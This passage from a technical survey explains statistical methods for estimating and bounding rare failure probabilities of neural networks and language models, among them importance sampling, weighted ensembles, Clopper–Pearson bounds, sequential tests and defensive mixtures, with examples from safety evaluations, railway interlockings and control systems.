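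The Itakura–Saito loss is a proper scoring rule, so people get the best expected score by reporting their honest expectation of p. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ does best to report the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁸. That is about fifty times the true value if p is 10⁻⁹, and about half the true value if p is 10⁻⁷. Under the even-handed loss with α = 1.5, the best report is 10⁻⁸, midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The choice of α therefore depends on how much harm an underestimate would do. For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest values from 3 to 6.

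An estimator that usually overestimates cannot replace an upper bound. At α = 2, even the most extreme overestimate, p̂ = 1 for a token with p = 10⁻⁹, gives a loss of less than 20, so Recombination must have badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens to have average losses of 2,017 and 857.

Repeating a run does not reveal these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran splitting and recombination five times on each of 264 test cases. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithmic error, and the rest came from differences between tokens. Five runs of activation splitting could therefore give nearly identical estimates that are all wrong by a factor of a thousand.

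The likely cause is the curve that splitting uses to approximate the true distribution of activations. On the hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu tried curves with lighter and heavier tails on 12 tokens. With an ordinary bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. One estimate was that low with their default curve, which has a heavier tail, and none were with a still heavier tail. They had chosen the default by tuning on tokens common enough for plain sampling to measure, with p between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the tail has the same shape for rarer tokens. Like the four older methods, splitting gives no coverage guarantee.

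### Random answers to a fixed prompt

Importance sampling over a model's answers avoids the curve-fitting problem because a tester can compute each answer's probability exactly. Angell and colleagues sample from a blend of the original model and their deliberately unsafe version of it. This blend satisfies the support condition. They tune this proposal distribution for each model on a tenth of the 313 harmful requests, then draw 1,000 answers to every request and compare the estimates with those from plain sampling of 10,000 answers.

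*Point Estimates and High-Confidence Upper Bounds for the Failure Probability of Neural Networks* reports that importance sampling matches the plain-sampling estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. On questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts, importance sampling did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest where flattering or made-up answers were rarest.

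The reference values are uncertain, which limits what this comparison can establish. A probability of 10⁻³ corresponds to ten harmful answers in 10,000, with an exact 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (Angell and colleagues give the same interval, with a misprint in the upper end.) A probability of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to one harmful answer in 10,000, with an interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the upper end is about 220 times the lower end.

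The comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the model with the fewest harmful answers, this left about 56 of the 313 requests. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, but 10,000 plain samples are too few to check a number that small. The method is therefore well tested down to about 10⁻³, and below 10⁻⁴ its accuracy depends on whether the proposal covers every important kind of harmful answer. The estimate is unbiased but has no guaranteed interval.

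Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without a proposal. Every token comes from the original model, and the method only changes how many samples continue from each partial answer:

1. Start N answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every answer by a few tokens.
3. Group partial answers that seem to be heading the same way. Early on, Liu and colleagues group them by the similarity of the model's internal activations, and later by the judge's score for the text so far.
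4. Give each group about the same number of continuations by drawing from its members at random, in proportion to their weights. Divide the group's total weight equally among the answers drawn.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

A small but promising group gets many continuations, each with a small weight. Since the group's total weight stays the same, the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, though bad grouping increases the variance.

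In their most detailed test, Liu and colleagues gave a small story-writing model the opening of a story about a mysterious cabinet and estimated how often it would continue with something toxic. They compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, an older technique that learns to steer partial answers towards the failure. Each method had 14,336 samples per run. The plain-sampling row below is calculated from the reference value.

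| Method | Standard deviation of one run, relative to p | Runs that return 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 237% | 84% |
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 161% | 3% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by judge's score only | 386% | 6% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 300% | 11% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 348% | 13% |

The best version of the weighted ensemble needs about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same variance, which is a modest gain. The other three methods have a higher variance than plain sampling, but they return 0 much less often.

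Liu and colleagues emphasize a different figure, the error of the average over 40 runs, which is 4% for this version and 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. That comparison is weak because the reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million. Its exact confidence interval, from 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, includes both methods' averages.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, the weighted ensemble's advantage over plain sampling depended on how rare the harmful answers were. For a request about illegal goods with p = 0.0025, the ensemble's standard deviation was 27% of p, while plain sampling would have had 62%. For a disinformation request with p = 0.026, the ensemble was no more precise than plain sampling, at 20% against 19%. These results come from only five runs per method. They also conflict somewhat with the tenfold savings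 that Angell and colleagues report, since Angell and colleagues' method overestimated the illegal-goods probability by 129% in these tests. Both groups may be right, because Angell and colleagues averaged over many requests, while Liu and colleagues ran a rival's method on a few.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold on another story, which raised the true failure probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and estimated the new value from the old samples. The versions of the ensemble that group by internal activations were within about 2% of it. The two rival methods underestimated it by about 60% because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

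Liu and colleagues also prove that their estimate follows a normal distribution when N is large enough, which in principle gives an approximate confidence interval. But N = 14,336 was not large enough in the cabinet test. The estimate's standard deviation was 161% of p, so a normal 95% interval around the true value would extend far below zero.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) give intervals for their estimates in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They study a model with a few million parameters that writes children's stories, and estimate how often its text is very hard to read. Their sampler cuts a finished story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours hard-to-read text. They run the sampler with several strengths of this preference and combine all the samples into one estimate. The estimate approaches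 p as the number of samples grows, but it may be biased in a finite run.

Dorman and colleagues compute the intervals with the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the collected data and measures how much it varies. The intervals have approximate coverage, and they don't widen to account for types of unreadable story that the sampler never reached.

### Estimates without sampling

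For some networks, a tester can calculate a small probability from the weights without running the network on any inputs. For example, if an artificial neuron adds up many independent, normally distributed inputs, its output is also normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation that follow from the weights. The chance that the output exceeds its mean by at least six standard deviations is about 10⁻⁹, and calculating it is no harder than calculating the chance of a common event.

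Real networks pass such sums through nonlinear functions, so the distributions are no longer normal. In May 2026 Wilson Wu, Jacob Hilton, Paul Christiano and others published a method for tracking these distributions approximately. According to Parulekar and Liu's summary, it describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants, which are numbers that capture a distribution's mean, spread, skew and finer details, and calculates how each layer changes them. The method can be more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, including on low-probability events.

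So far, the results apply to wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Training creates structure that random weights lack, and nobody has shown that the approximation stays accurate for trained networks. The theoretical guarantees cover accuracy on the random networks, so they are not confidence statements about p for a trained model. An ordinary confidence interval isn't available either, because there is no sampling error to build one from.

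### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even perfect estimates for a few hundred prompts are not enough to predict what will happen with the millions of prompts that users send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues address this problem with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. They estimate the query-risk of each prompt in a test set, look at how quickly the risk rises among the worst prompts, and extend that trend to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. Dorman and colleagues note that the work covered production models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families.

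The forecast does not estimate p, the average failure probability. It estimates the largest query-risk that a deployment is likely to meet. If F(τ) is the fraction of prompts whose query-risk is at most τ, and users send n independent prompts from the same distribution, then

Pr[at least one prompt has a query-risk above τ] = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

A tester can estimate F(τ) by counting as long as some test prompts exceed τ. If one prompt in a thousand exceeds τ, a thousand test prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one. If no test prompt exceeds τ, counting gives an estimate of zero, and the tester has to assume a shape for the tail.

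Angell and colleagues criticize the inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast. To save compute, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed, handwritten harmful answer as a proxy for the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead. From 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, they used a random 30% to forecast the worst query-risk in the other 70%, and found that the forecasts matched well.

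This test was easy because the second set was only 2.3 times larger than the first, while a deployment may be millions of times larger. Each request also had 25 rewordings, so practically every request appeared in both sets. The "true" values in the second set were themselves importance-sampling estimates, so both they and the forecasts would omit any kind of harmful answer that the proposal missed. The forecasts have no coverage guarantee for deployment, and their reliability depends on the assumed tail and on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the testers.

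## What a high-confidence upper bound promises

The estimates for language models carry no guarantee about any single run. A high-confidence upper bound does. Let K be the number of failures in n samples, and let b(K) be the bound that a procedure reports when it finds K failures. The procedure is valid at confidence 1−δ if

Pr[b(K) ≥ p] ≥ 1−δ, for every p between 0 and 1.

The left-hand side is the procedure's coverage at p, which is the long-run fraction of tests in which the bound holds.

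The guarantee must hold for every p. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many common methods reach their stated confidence only on average over all values of p. Such an average is nearly worthless for rare failures, because values of p below one in a million make up only a millionth of the range from 0 to 1. A method could be wrong on all of them without visibly lowering its average.

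### What "95% confidence" is about

The 95% applies before the samples are drawn, while b is still random. After the test, b and p are both fixed numbers, and b either lies below p or it doesn't.

A 95% confidence level describes how often a procedure gives a correct bound, which may differ from how confident a tester should be in a particular bound. Suppose a procedure ignores the network, rolls a twenty-sided die, and reports b = 0 if the die shows a 1 and b = 1 otherwise. Since b = 1 always holds and b = 0 is wrong for any network that can fail, the coverage for such networks is exactly 95% and the procedure is valid. But a tester who gets b = 1 knows that the bound is correct, while a tester who gets b = 0 has no reason to believe it.

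Real procedures have a milder version of the same problem. The lowest possible bound from the million-sample test is 3 × 10⁻⁶. If p is below that, the bound can never be wrong. If p is 4 × 10⁻⁶, 1.8% of runs find no failures, and each of those runs gives a false bound. Suppose a regulator collects only the certificates with a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶. None of them is false if every submitted network had p = 10⁻⁹, but all of them are false if every network had p = 4 × 10⁻⁶, though few networks would then have received one. To say how likely p is to lie below a particular b, we therefore have to assume which values of p were plausible beforehand, and a confidence level involves no such assumption.

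### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard valid method in 1934. It uses the fact that the number of failures in n independent samples follows a binomial distribution. After finding k failures, the tester reports the value of b that solves

Σ C(n, i) × bⁱ × (1−b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, with i running from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the failure probability were b. Any larger failure probability would make a result this good less likely than δ. (In software, b is the 1−δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.)

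The bound is valid because it falls below the true p only when the tester finds so few failures that a count that low or lower has probability less than δ under p. Let k* be the largest such count. The bound is wrong exactly when the number of failures K is at most k*, and by the definition of k* this happens with probability less than δ.

For a clean run only the term i = 0 remains, and the equation becomes (1−b)ⁿ = δ. Its solution is

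b = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the upper bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. This is known as the "rule of three". James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to physicians in a 1983 article on how to interpret a study in which the event of interest never occurred. The bound grows slowly with confidence, to about 4.6/n at 99% and 6.9/n at 99.9%.

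Many programs instead report a two-sided interval, which splits δ between an upper and a lower bound. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use this interval to bound the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. After n trials with no failures, the upper bound is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. This is about 23% higher than the one-sided bound, and the tester gains nothing from the split because the lower bound is zero.

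Nazeri and colleagues also note that the bounds jump. Each harmful answer pushes the upper bound up abruptly, after which it declines again as harmless answers accumulate. The jumps matter less as failures add up, and the bound then approaches the ordinary estimate k/n:

| Failures found, k | 95% upper bound | Bound divided by k/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | – |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6 |
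| 10 | 17/n | 1.7 |
| 100 | 118/n | 1.2 |

### Other formulas for the same million samples

Several other formulas claim to give a 95% upper bound. After a million clean samples they disagree enormously:

| Method | Bound | Valid for every p? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 0 | No |
| Wilson | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | No |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Chernoff | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | Yes |

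The textbook normal interval sets its 95% upper bound by adding 1.645 estimated standard errors to the sample frequency. With no failures, both the frequency and its estimated standard error are 0, so the upper bound is also 0. At p = 10⁻⁹, nearly every run of a million samples has no failures, so the nominal 95% bound is at least p in only 0.1% of runs.

Even when a few failures are found, the normal interval can still miss p too often. Bai and Lam simulated 100,000 experiments with p = 10⁻⁶ and five failures expected in each. The two-sided normal interval, nominally 95%, contained p in 87.0% of them, and the Clopper–Pearson interval in 98.0%. By direct calculation, the normal interval's upper end is below p in 12.5% of runs, which makes the network look safer than it is, and its lower end is above p in only 0.5%.

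Wilson's interval replaces the estimated standard error with one that depends on the candidate value of p, which works much better. Its bound after a clean run is still slightly too small. A network with p just above 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ has a clean run, and so gets a false bound, 6.7% of the time instead of at most 5%. Bai and Lam recommend Wilson's interval because it performs well in practice, but prefer Clopper–Pearson when the confidence level has to be guaranteed. To keep that guarantee, Clopper–Pearson usually has to cover p more than 95% of the time, since failures come in whole numbers and the error rate can't be set to exactly 5%.

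Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound but is a poor choice for rare failures. It adds the same margin, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), to every estimate, so the margin has to be wide enough for p = 0.5, where the sample frequency varies most. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, warn that a fixed absolute error stops being useful once the event is rare. For common events, the inefficiency is modest. Budde and colleagues calculate that estimating any p to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. But to bring the upper bound down to 10⁻⁹, Hoeffding's inequality needs 1.5 × 10¹⁸ samples without a failure, 500 million times as many as Clopper–Pearson. The Chernoff bound, whose margin shrinks with p, needs no more than twice as many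 as Clopper–Pearson. A loose bound is therefore sometimes due more to the choice of formula than to a shortage of data.

### Statistical model checking

Engineers used such bounds on other systems long before anyone applied them to language models. In statistical model checking, they state a required property in a formal language, simulate the system many times, check each simulation against the property, and infer the probability that the system satisfies it. *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (Cappart, Limbrée et al., 2016) applies this method to a railway interlocking, the control system that keeps trains from colliding or derailing, at a Belgian station with 32 routes and 12 signals. The properties included that no track segment holds two trains at once during a simulation of a given length, and that a set of points never moves under a train. Checking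 every state the station could be in was infeasible, so the simulator let trains arrive at random times and recorded what happened.

Legay and Delahaye (2010) emphasize in *Statistical Model Checking* that the method needs only a system that one can run. It therefore suits neural networks too. Its two main forms are estimation, which fixes the number of runs n beforehand and reports an interval for the failure probability p, and hypothesis testing, which checks only whether p is below a threshold.

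No test can reliably distinguish a p just below the threshold from one just above it. The tester therefore picks two values, p₀ < p₁, and the gap between them is called the indifference region. The test should accept a network with p ≤ p₀ and reject one with p ≥ p₁. For any p in the gap, either result is acceptable. In the simplest design, a single sampling plan, the tester draws n samples and accepts the network if at most c of them fail.

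Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides as it goes. After m samples with d failures, it computes how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does:

ratio = (p₁/p₀)ᵈ × ((1−p₁)/(1−p₀))ᵐ⁻ᵈ.

If α is the tolerated chance of rejecting a good network and β the tolerated chance of accepting a bad one, the test rejects when the ratio reaches (1−β)/α, accepts when it falls to β/(1−α), and otherwise draws another sample. (Legay and Delahaye print the two verdicts the wrong way round.)

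If p₀ is 10⁻⁷, p₁ is 10⁻⁶ and both error rates are 5%, the test accepts when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects when it rises to 19. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 10, and a million samples without a failure multiply it by about 0.4.

- If no sample fails, the test accepts after about 3.3 million samples.
- One failure delays acceptance by about 2.6 million samples.
- Two failures within the first 1.8 million samples lead to rejection.

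For a network with p = 10⁻⁷, the test takes about 4 million samples on average. The smallest single sampling plan with the same error rates takes 6.3 million and allows two failures.

Wald's limits are approximations. They guarantee that the two actual error rates add up to no more than α + β, but one of them may slightly exceed its target, here 5.3% instead of 5%. In an example from Legay and Delahaye with targets of 20% and 10%, the actual rates in simulation were 17.5% and 8.2%. The more important limitation is that the test returns a verdict but no bound. A tester who accepts the network can claim only that p is below 10⁻⁶, even if the samples would have supported a smaller bound.

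### Stopping at a convenient moment

The Clopper–Pearson proof assumes that n does not depend on the results. Suppose a tester wants to report b = 10⁻⁶, recomputes the bound after every sample, and stops as soon as it is low enough. The tester stops after 3.0 million samples if none has failed, after 4.7 million if one has, after 6.3 million if two have, and so on.

Suppose the true p is slightly above 10⁻⁶, so that any report that p is at most 10⁻⁶ is false. The chance of seeing no failures in 3.0 million samples, and so making a false report, is 5%, as intended. But a tester who sees a failure keeps sampling, and a second chance to report the bound at 4.7 million samples adds 2.6 percentage points to the probability of a false report. A third chance at 6.3 million adds 1.8 points. With a budget of 10.5 million samples, which allows up to five failures, the total reaches about 13%. With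 an unlimited budget, the tester is almost certain to get the desired bound eventually. Each bound is valid on its own, but the tester keeps sampling until one is low enough to report.

Discarding runs that contain a failure weakens the guarantee in the same way, but faster. If a tester starts again after each such run, a network with p = b has a 40% chance of producing at least one clean run in ten attempts.

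This mistake is common. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of eleven tools for statistical model checking. Of the eight that can estimate a probability from a fixed number of samples, five used a valid method. Of the ten that can set the number of samples automatically, only two used a valid method, and both relied on the Hoeffding formula, which requires more samples than necessary. One popular tool keeps sampling until its Clopper–Pearson interval is narrow enough, which invalidates an otherwise exact method.

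Stopping early is harmless while the run is still clean. The bound first drops below p at the length where a clean run has a probability of δ or less. Any later false bound also requires the run to have been clean up to that length, so the chance of ever reporting a false bound is at most δ. A tester may therefore check a clean record at any time and report 3/n. Early stopping causes a problem only when the tester continues past a failure and still uses the ordinary formula.

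To continue testing safely, the tester has to divide up δ. Budde and colleagues describe a correction by Jesse Frey that applies a stricter confidence level at every check, chosen to give the correct overall coverage. Finding that level becomes very hard beyond a few hundred to a thousand samples, which is far too few for rare failures. A cruder scheme is easy to compute at any size. It uses δ/2 in the Clopper–Pearson formula while there are no failures, δ/4 after one, δ/8 after two, and so on. By the argument for clean runs, the chance of ever reporting a false bound at a given number of failures is at most that number's share of δ. The shares add up to δ, so the chance of ever reporting any false bound is at most δ. The 95% bounds become 3.7/n, 6.4/n and 9.0/n for zero, one and two failures, compared with 3.0/n, 4.7/n and 6.3/n for a test of fixed size. Bounds like these, which stay valid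 whenever testing stops, form a confidence sequence.

### Bounds for language models in practice

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for tests of this kind on language models. A Lumos program builds a random prompt, usually by picking connected items from a graph, sends it to the model and passes the judge's verdict to a statistical routine. Its first line sets δ, the number of samples and the formula, which is Clopper–Pearson in most of the examples.

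One sample can be a whole conversation. One program uses a graph of thousands of harmful questions, with links between those of similar meaning. It follows the links, gives the model three questions in a row, and counts the conversation as safe only if all three answers are safe. The resulting bound applies to conversations produced in this way.

Clopper–Pearson requires independent samples that all have the same failure probability. Lumos therefore starts every run from the same state with fresh random numbers. Chaudhary and colleagues also require that outside tools, including the judge, keep nothing from one run to the next and do not change during the test. For example, a language model used as the judge needs a new session for every answer.

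In Chaudhary and colleagues' driving tests, a model that can read images answers a question about a simulated street scene. In one test, the road is always clear and the question is whether a right turn is possible. In heavy rain, Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, was right only 6% of the time. The 95% interval from 200 scenes was 3% to 10% for correct answers, so the failure probability lies between 90% and 97%. In clear weather, the interval for correct answers was 78% to 88%.

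Two hundred samples are enough to detect a failure this common but too few to show that a failure is rare, because even with no observed failures, the two-sided interval would have an upper bound of 1.8%.

Lumos can also handle results that are not yes or no. In a privacy test, a separate program calculated, for each of 50 prompts, a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the model reveals a private email address. The binomial formula does not apply to such numbers, so Chaudhary and colleagues used an inequality that accounts for the sample variance. Averaged over ten tests, the resulting lower and upper bounds on the chance of a leak from Qwen-3 4B were 24% and 48%.

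Chaudhary and colleagues argue that black-box certification offers the strongest guarantee attainable in practice, because methods that analyse a network's internals do not scale to modern language models. If they are right, the strength of any practical guarantee has a hard limit.

### Why no black-box method can do better

Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025) note in *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* that precise intervals for rare events need infeasibly many samples. A better formula would not remove this requirement. Consider any procedure that draws n samples from the original distribution, uses only the inputs and whether each output is a failure, and reports an upper bound b when it observes no failures. Suppose the procedure is valid at confidence 1−δ for every possible network.

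1. Consider a network whose failure probability p is slightly larger than b.
2. The chance that all n samples from this network are clean is (1−p)ⁿ.
3. Whenever they are, the procedure reports b, which is below p and therefore wrong.
4. Validity allows errors in at most a fraction δ of runs, so (1−p)ⁿ ≤ δ.
5. This holds for every p above b, however close, so (1−b)ⁿ ≤ δ as well.

Rearranging gives b ≥ 1 − δ^(1/n), or about ln(1/δ)/n. The Clopper–Pearson bound for a run with no failures equals 1 − δ^(1/n), so it is the best possible in that case.

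The proof depends on the first step. A tester who knows nothing about the network's structure cannot rule out a network that behaves perfectly on all n tested inputs and fails on others with a total probability just above b. Sampling from a different distribution or using knowledge of the network's internals can get around the limit, because each of these changes what the tester sees or knows. Cleverer statistics on the same clean samples cannot. (A procedure with its own source of randomness, such as the twenty-sided die, can report a smaller number now and then, but only rarely enough to keep the total error below δ.)

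The numbers of clean samples needed follow directly:

| Bound to certify | At 95% confidence | At 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 6.9 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.5 trillion | 17 trillion |

Drawing three billion samples is feasible for a very small model. If a run as large as Wu and Hilton's reference runs produced no failures, it would certify with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A large model that writes long answers would have to write as many of them as ChatGPT did in slightly more than a day in mid-2025 to reach three billion samples.

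The last row gives the limit on the risk per message that keeps the chance of a catastrophe in one day of that traffic below 0.1%. Certifying that limit with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 days' worth of messages, or eight years, without a catastrophe. Whatever the traffic or the length of the period, showing with 95% confidence that the risk per period is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 periods' worth of use without a catastrophe.

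### The chance of passing

These sample sizes assume a test with no failures, but a network that meets the target may still fail during the test. With n = 3/b, a network with failure probability p passes without a failure with probability (1−p)ⁿ, or about e^(−3p/b). At p = b this is about 5%, the most that 95% confidence allows. The network passes about 22% of the time if p is half of b, and about 74% of the time if p is a tenth of b. To have a 95% chance of passing, it must have a failure probability about 58 times smaller than b.

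Allowing a few failures makes the test fairer to good networks, as long as the tester settles the allowance beforehand. Each plan in the table certifies the same bound b at 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed | Samples needed | Passes if p = b | Passes if p = b/2 | Passes if p = b/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/b | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/b | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3/b | 5% | 39% | 97% |
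| 10 | 17/b | 5% | 77% | over 99.9% |

If a network's true failure probability is 10⁻¹⁰, a developer trying to certify that it is at most 10⁻⁹ has a one-in-four chance of not getting the certificate with three billion samples, and about a 3% chance with 6.3 billion. If the true value is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is half the target, even 17 billion samples leave a 23% chance of not getting it.

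## Upper bounds from importance sampling and splitting

A tester who draws n samples from D and finds no failures cannot certify a failure probability much below 3/n. Importance sampling and splitting draw from other distributions, so this limit does not apply to them directly, and their estimates often have standard errors of a few percent. Adding two standard errors to such an estimate does not necessarily give a valid upper bound.

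This fails when the proposal rarely samples a failure mode. In the earlier example with modes A and B, a typical run gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸ with a standard error of 1%, so the supposed bound is 1.02 × 10⁻⁸. The true p is 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, and the bound is too low in 999 runs out of 1,000.

The true variance would give a valid bound, but the tester has only the sample variance, which reflects only the weights that were sampled. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026), a paper on controllers for power grids, describes a weighted estimate as "blind to probability mass carried by weights that were never sampled". The paper derives a rigorous bound, but it becomes vacuous in the hardest setting, so the paper reports estimates with standard errors there.

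Unbiasedness does not give an upper bound on p, because an unbiased estimate can still be far too low most of the time. Unbiasedness limits only how often the estimate is far too high, so a twentieth of the estimate is a valid 95% lower bound on p.

### The empirical Bernstein inequality

To get a valid upper bound, the tester needs a limit M on the weight of every possible failure, including those that the run did not produce. Maurer and Pontil proved a suitable inequality in 2009 for samples between 0 and 1, and Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, rescaled it to weighted samples. Count each harmless sample as 0 and each failure as its weight. Let p̂ be the average of these n values and V their sample variance. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

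p ≤ p̂ + √(2V × ln(2/δ)/n) + 7M × ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)).

- The first term is the ordinary importance-sampling estimate.
- The second is a margin for the noise visible in the samples. At 95% confidence it equals about 2.7 standard errors.
- The third is a margin for failures that the run may have missed. It depends only on M, n and δ, so good results cannot shrink it.

In the two-mode example, M is 10 and n is 10,000, which makes the third term 0.0086. The resulting bound is valid but about 8,500 times the true p.

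The formula also assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that a tester who keeps sampling until the estimate settles loses the guarantee, as with Clopper–Pearson. They recommend a confidence-sequence version of the inequality. With this version, a poor proposal loosens the bound but never invalidates it. They prove this for importance sampling in general, though none of their experiments use it.

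### Defensive mixtures

Most proposals have no useful M, because a failure that the tester did not foresee can have an enormous weight. A defensive mixture, which Hesterberg described in 1995, fixes this by keeping some draws from the original distribution. For each sample, the tester draws from D with probability r and from a failure-seeking distribution S otherwise. The proposal is then

Q(s) = r × D(s) + (1−r) × S(s).

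Since Q(s) is at least r × D(s), the weight D(s)/Q(s) is at most 1/r for any S. Keeping half of the draws gives a bound of M = 2.

When the samples are a language model's answers, the tester has to choose between D and S once per answer, because mixing the two models' probabilities at every token limits the weight only to 1/r per token. For an answer of 100 tokens with r = 0.5, the weight could reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

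Suppose that p is 10⁻⁹ and S is perfect, meaning it produces only failures, in the same proportions as D. With r = 0.5, about half of one million draws are failures, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.1% of p. The first row below gives the 95% bound.

| Largest possible weight, M | Estimate | Noise margin | Margin for missed failures | Bound | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 |
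| 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 |

A million samples from D with no failures would have given a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the mixture's bound is almost six times as large, even though its estimate is nearly exact.

A better inequality could recover only part of this. Suppose the network also has failures that S never produces, with total probability h. They have weight M, so all n draws miss them with probability (1 − h/M)ⁿ, which is above 5% when h is below about 3M/n. Any valid 95% bound has to allow for these failures. With M = 2 and a million draws, that allowance is 6 × 10⁻⁶, twice the bound from a plain sampling run of the same size that finds no failures.

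The second row of the table requires a proof that no failure has a weight above 0.001. For example, the tester might know that every failure lies in a region R with probability 5 × 10⁻⁴ under D. The tester can then replace the half of the draws that came from D with draws from D restricted to R, where each input is 2,000 times as likely. This keeps the weight of every failure at or below 0.001, and the bound falls to about ten times p.

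The improvement comes entirely from knowing that there are no failures outside R, which can't be inferred from finding many failures inside it. Any proof that all weights are at most 0.001 also implies that p is at most 0.001, so the tester must know something about p before sampling.

*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) allows extreme weights. It bounds the error when every draw lands in a region where the weights are moderate, then shows that this is very likely to happen. The region has to grow with the number of draws, and the argument uses the shape of the boundary between failures and successes, which a tester of a large network usually doesn't know.

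### Tests on cruise control and a drone

Dietrich and colleagues tested the defensive mixture on two simulated control systems. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car that may brake. A simplified model, which assumes hard braking at 8 m/s², gives a set of starting distances and speeds that should be safe. The simulator uses a braking rate of only 3 m/s². Here p is the probability that a random start from this set leads to a collision within ten seconds. Plain sampling with 10⁸ runs gave an estimate of 0.00845 for p.

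The procedure has three stages:

1. Fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts which starts lead to failure and how uncertain each prediction is. Choose most new test points where the surrogate is uncertain and close to the predicted boundary, and a few at random.
2. Draw a convex shape around the predicted failures and let S be a distribution over that shape.
3. Draw fresh samples from the mixture of S and D, and apply the inequality.

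The gap between the bound and p shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the binomial bound from plain sampling. This faster rate cannot last as n grows, because the third term of the inequality shrinks as 1/n but the second shrinks only as 1/√n and eventually dominates unless the variance is zero. The variance is never zero in a defensive mixture, because some of the draws from D are harmless.

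In the second test, a drone with a 12-dimensional state had to stay within a range of heights. With a million samples, 15% of them from S, and a permitted error chance of one in a million, Dietrich and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | Upper bound | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive mixture | 0.0138 | 1.01 |
| Plain sampling | 0.0143 | 1.04 |

The reference value is 0.0137, again from 10⁸ plain samples. The inequality adds at least 0.0002 to the estimate at these settings, even with a perfect surrogate, so the estimate in this run must have been slightly below 0.0137. The shape around the predicted failures left out some real failures, which made the mixture less efficient but did not invalidate the bound, because 85% of the draws came from D.

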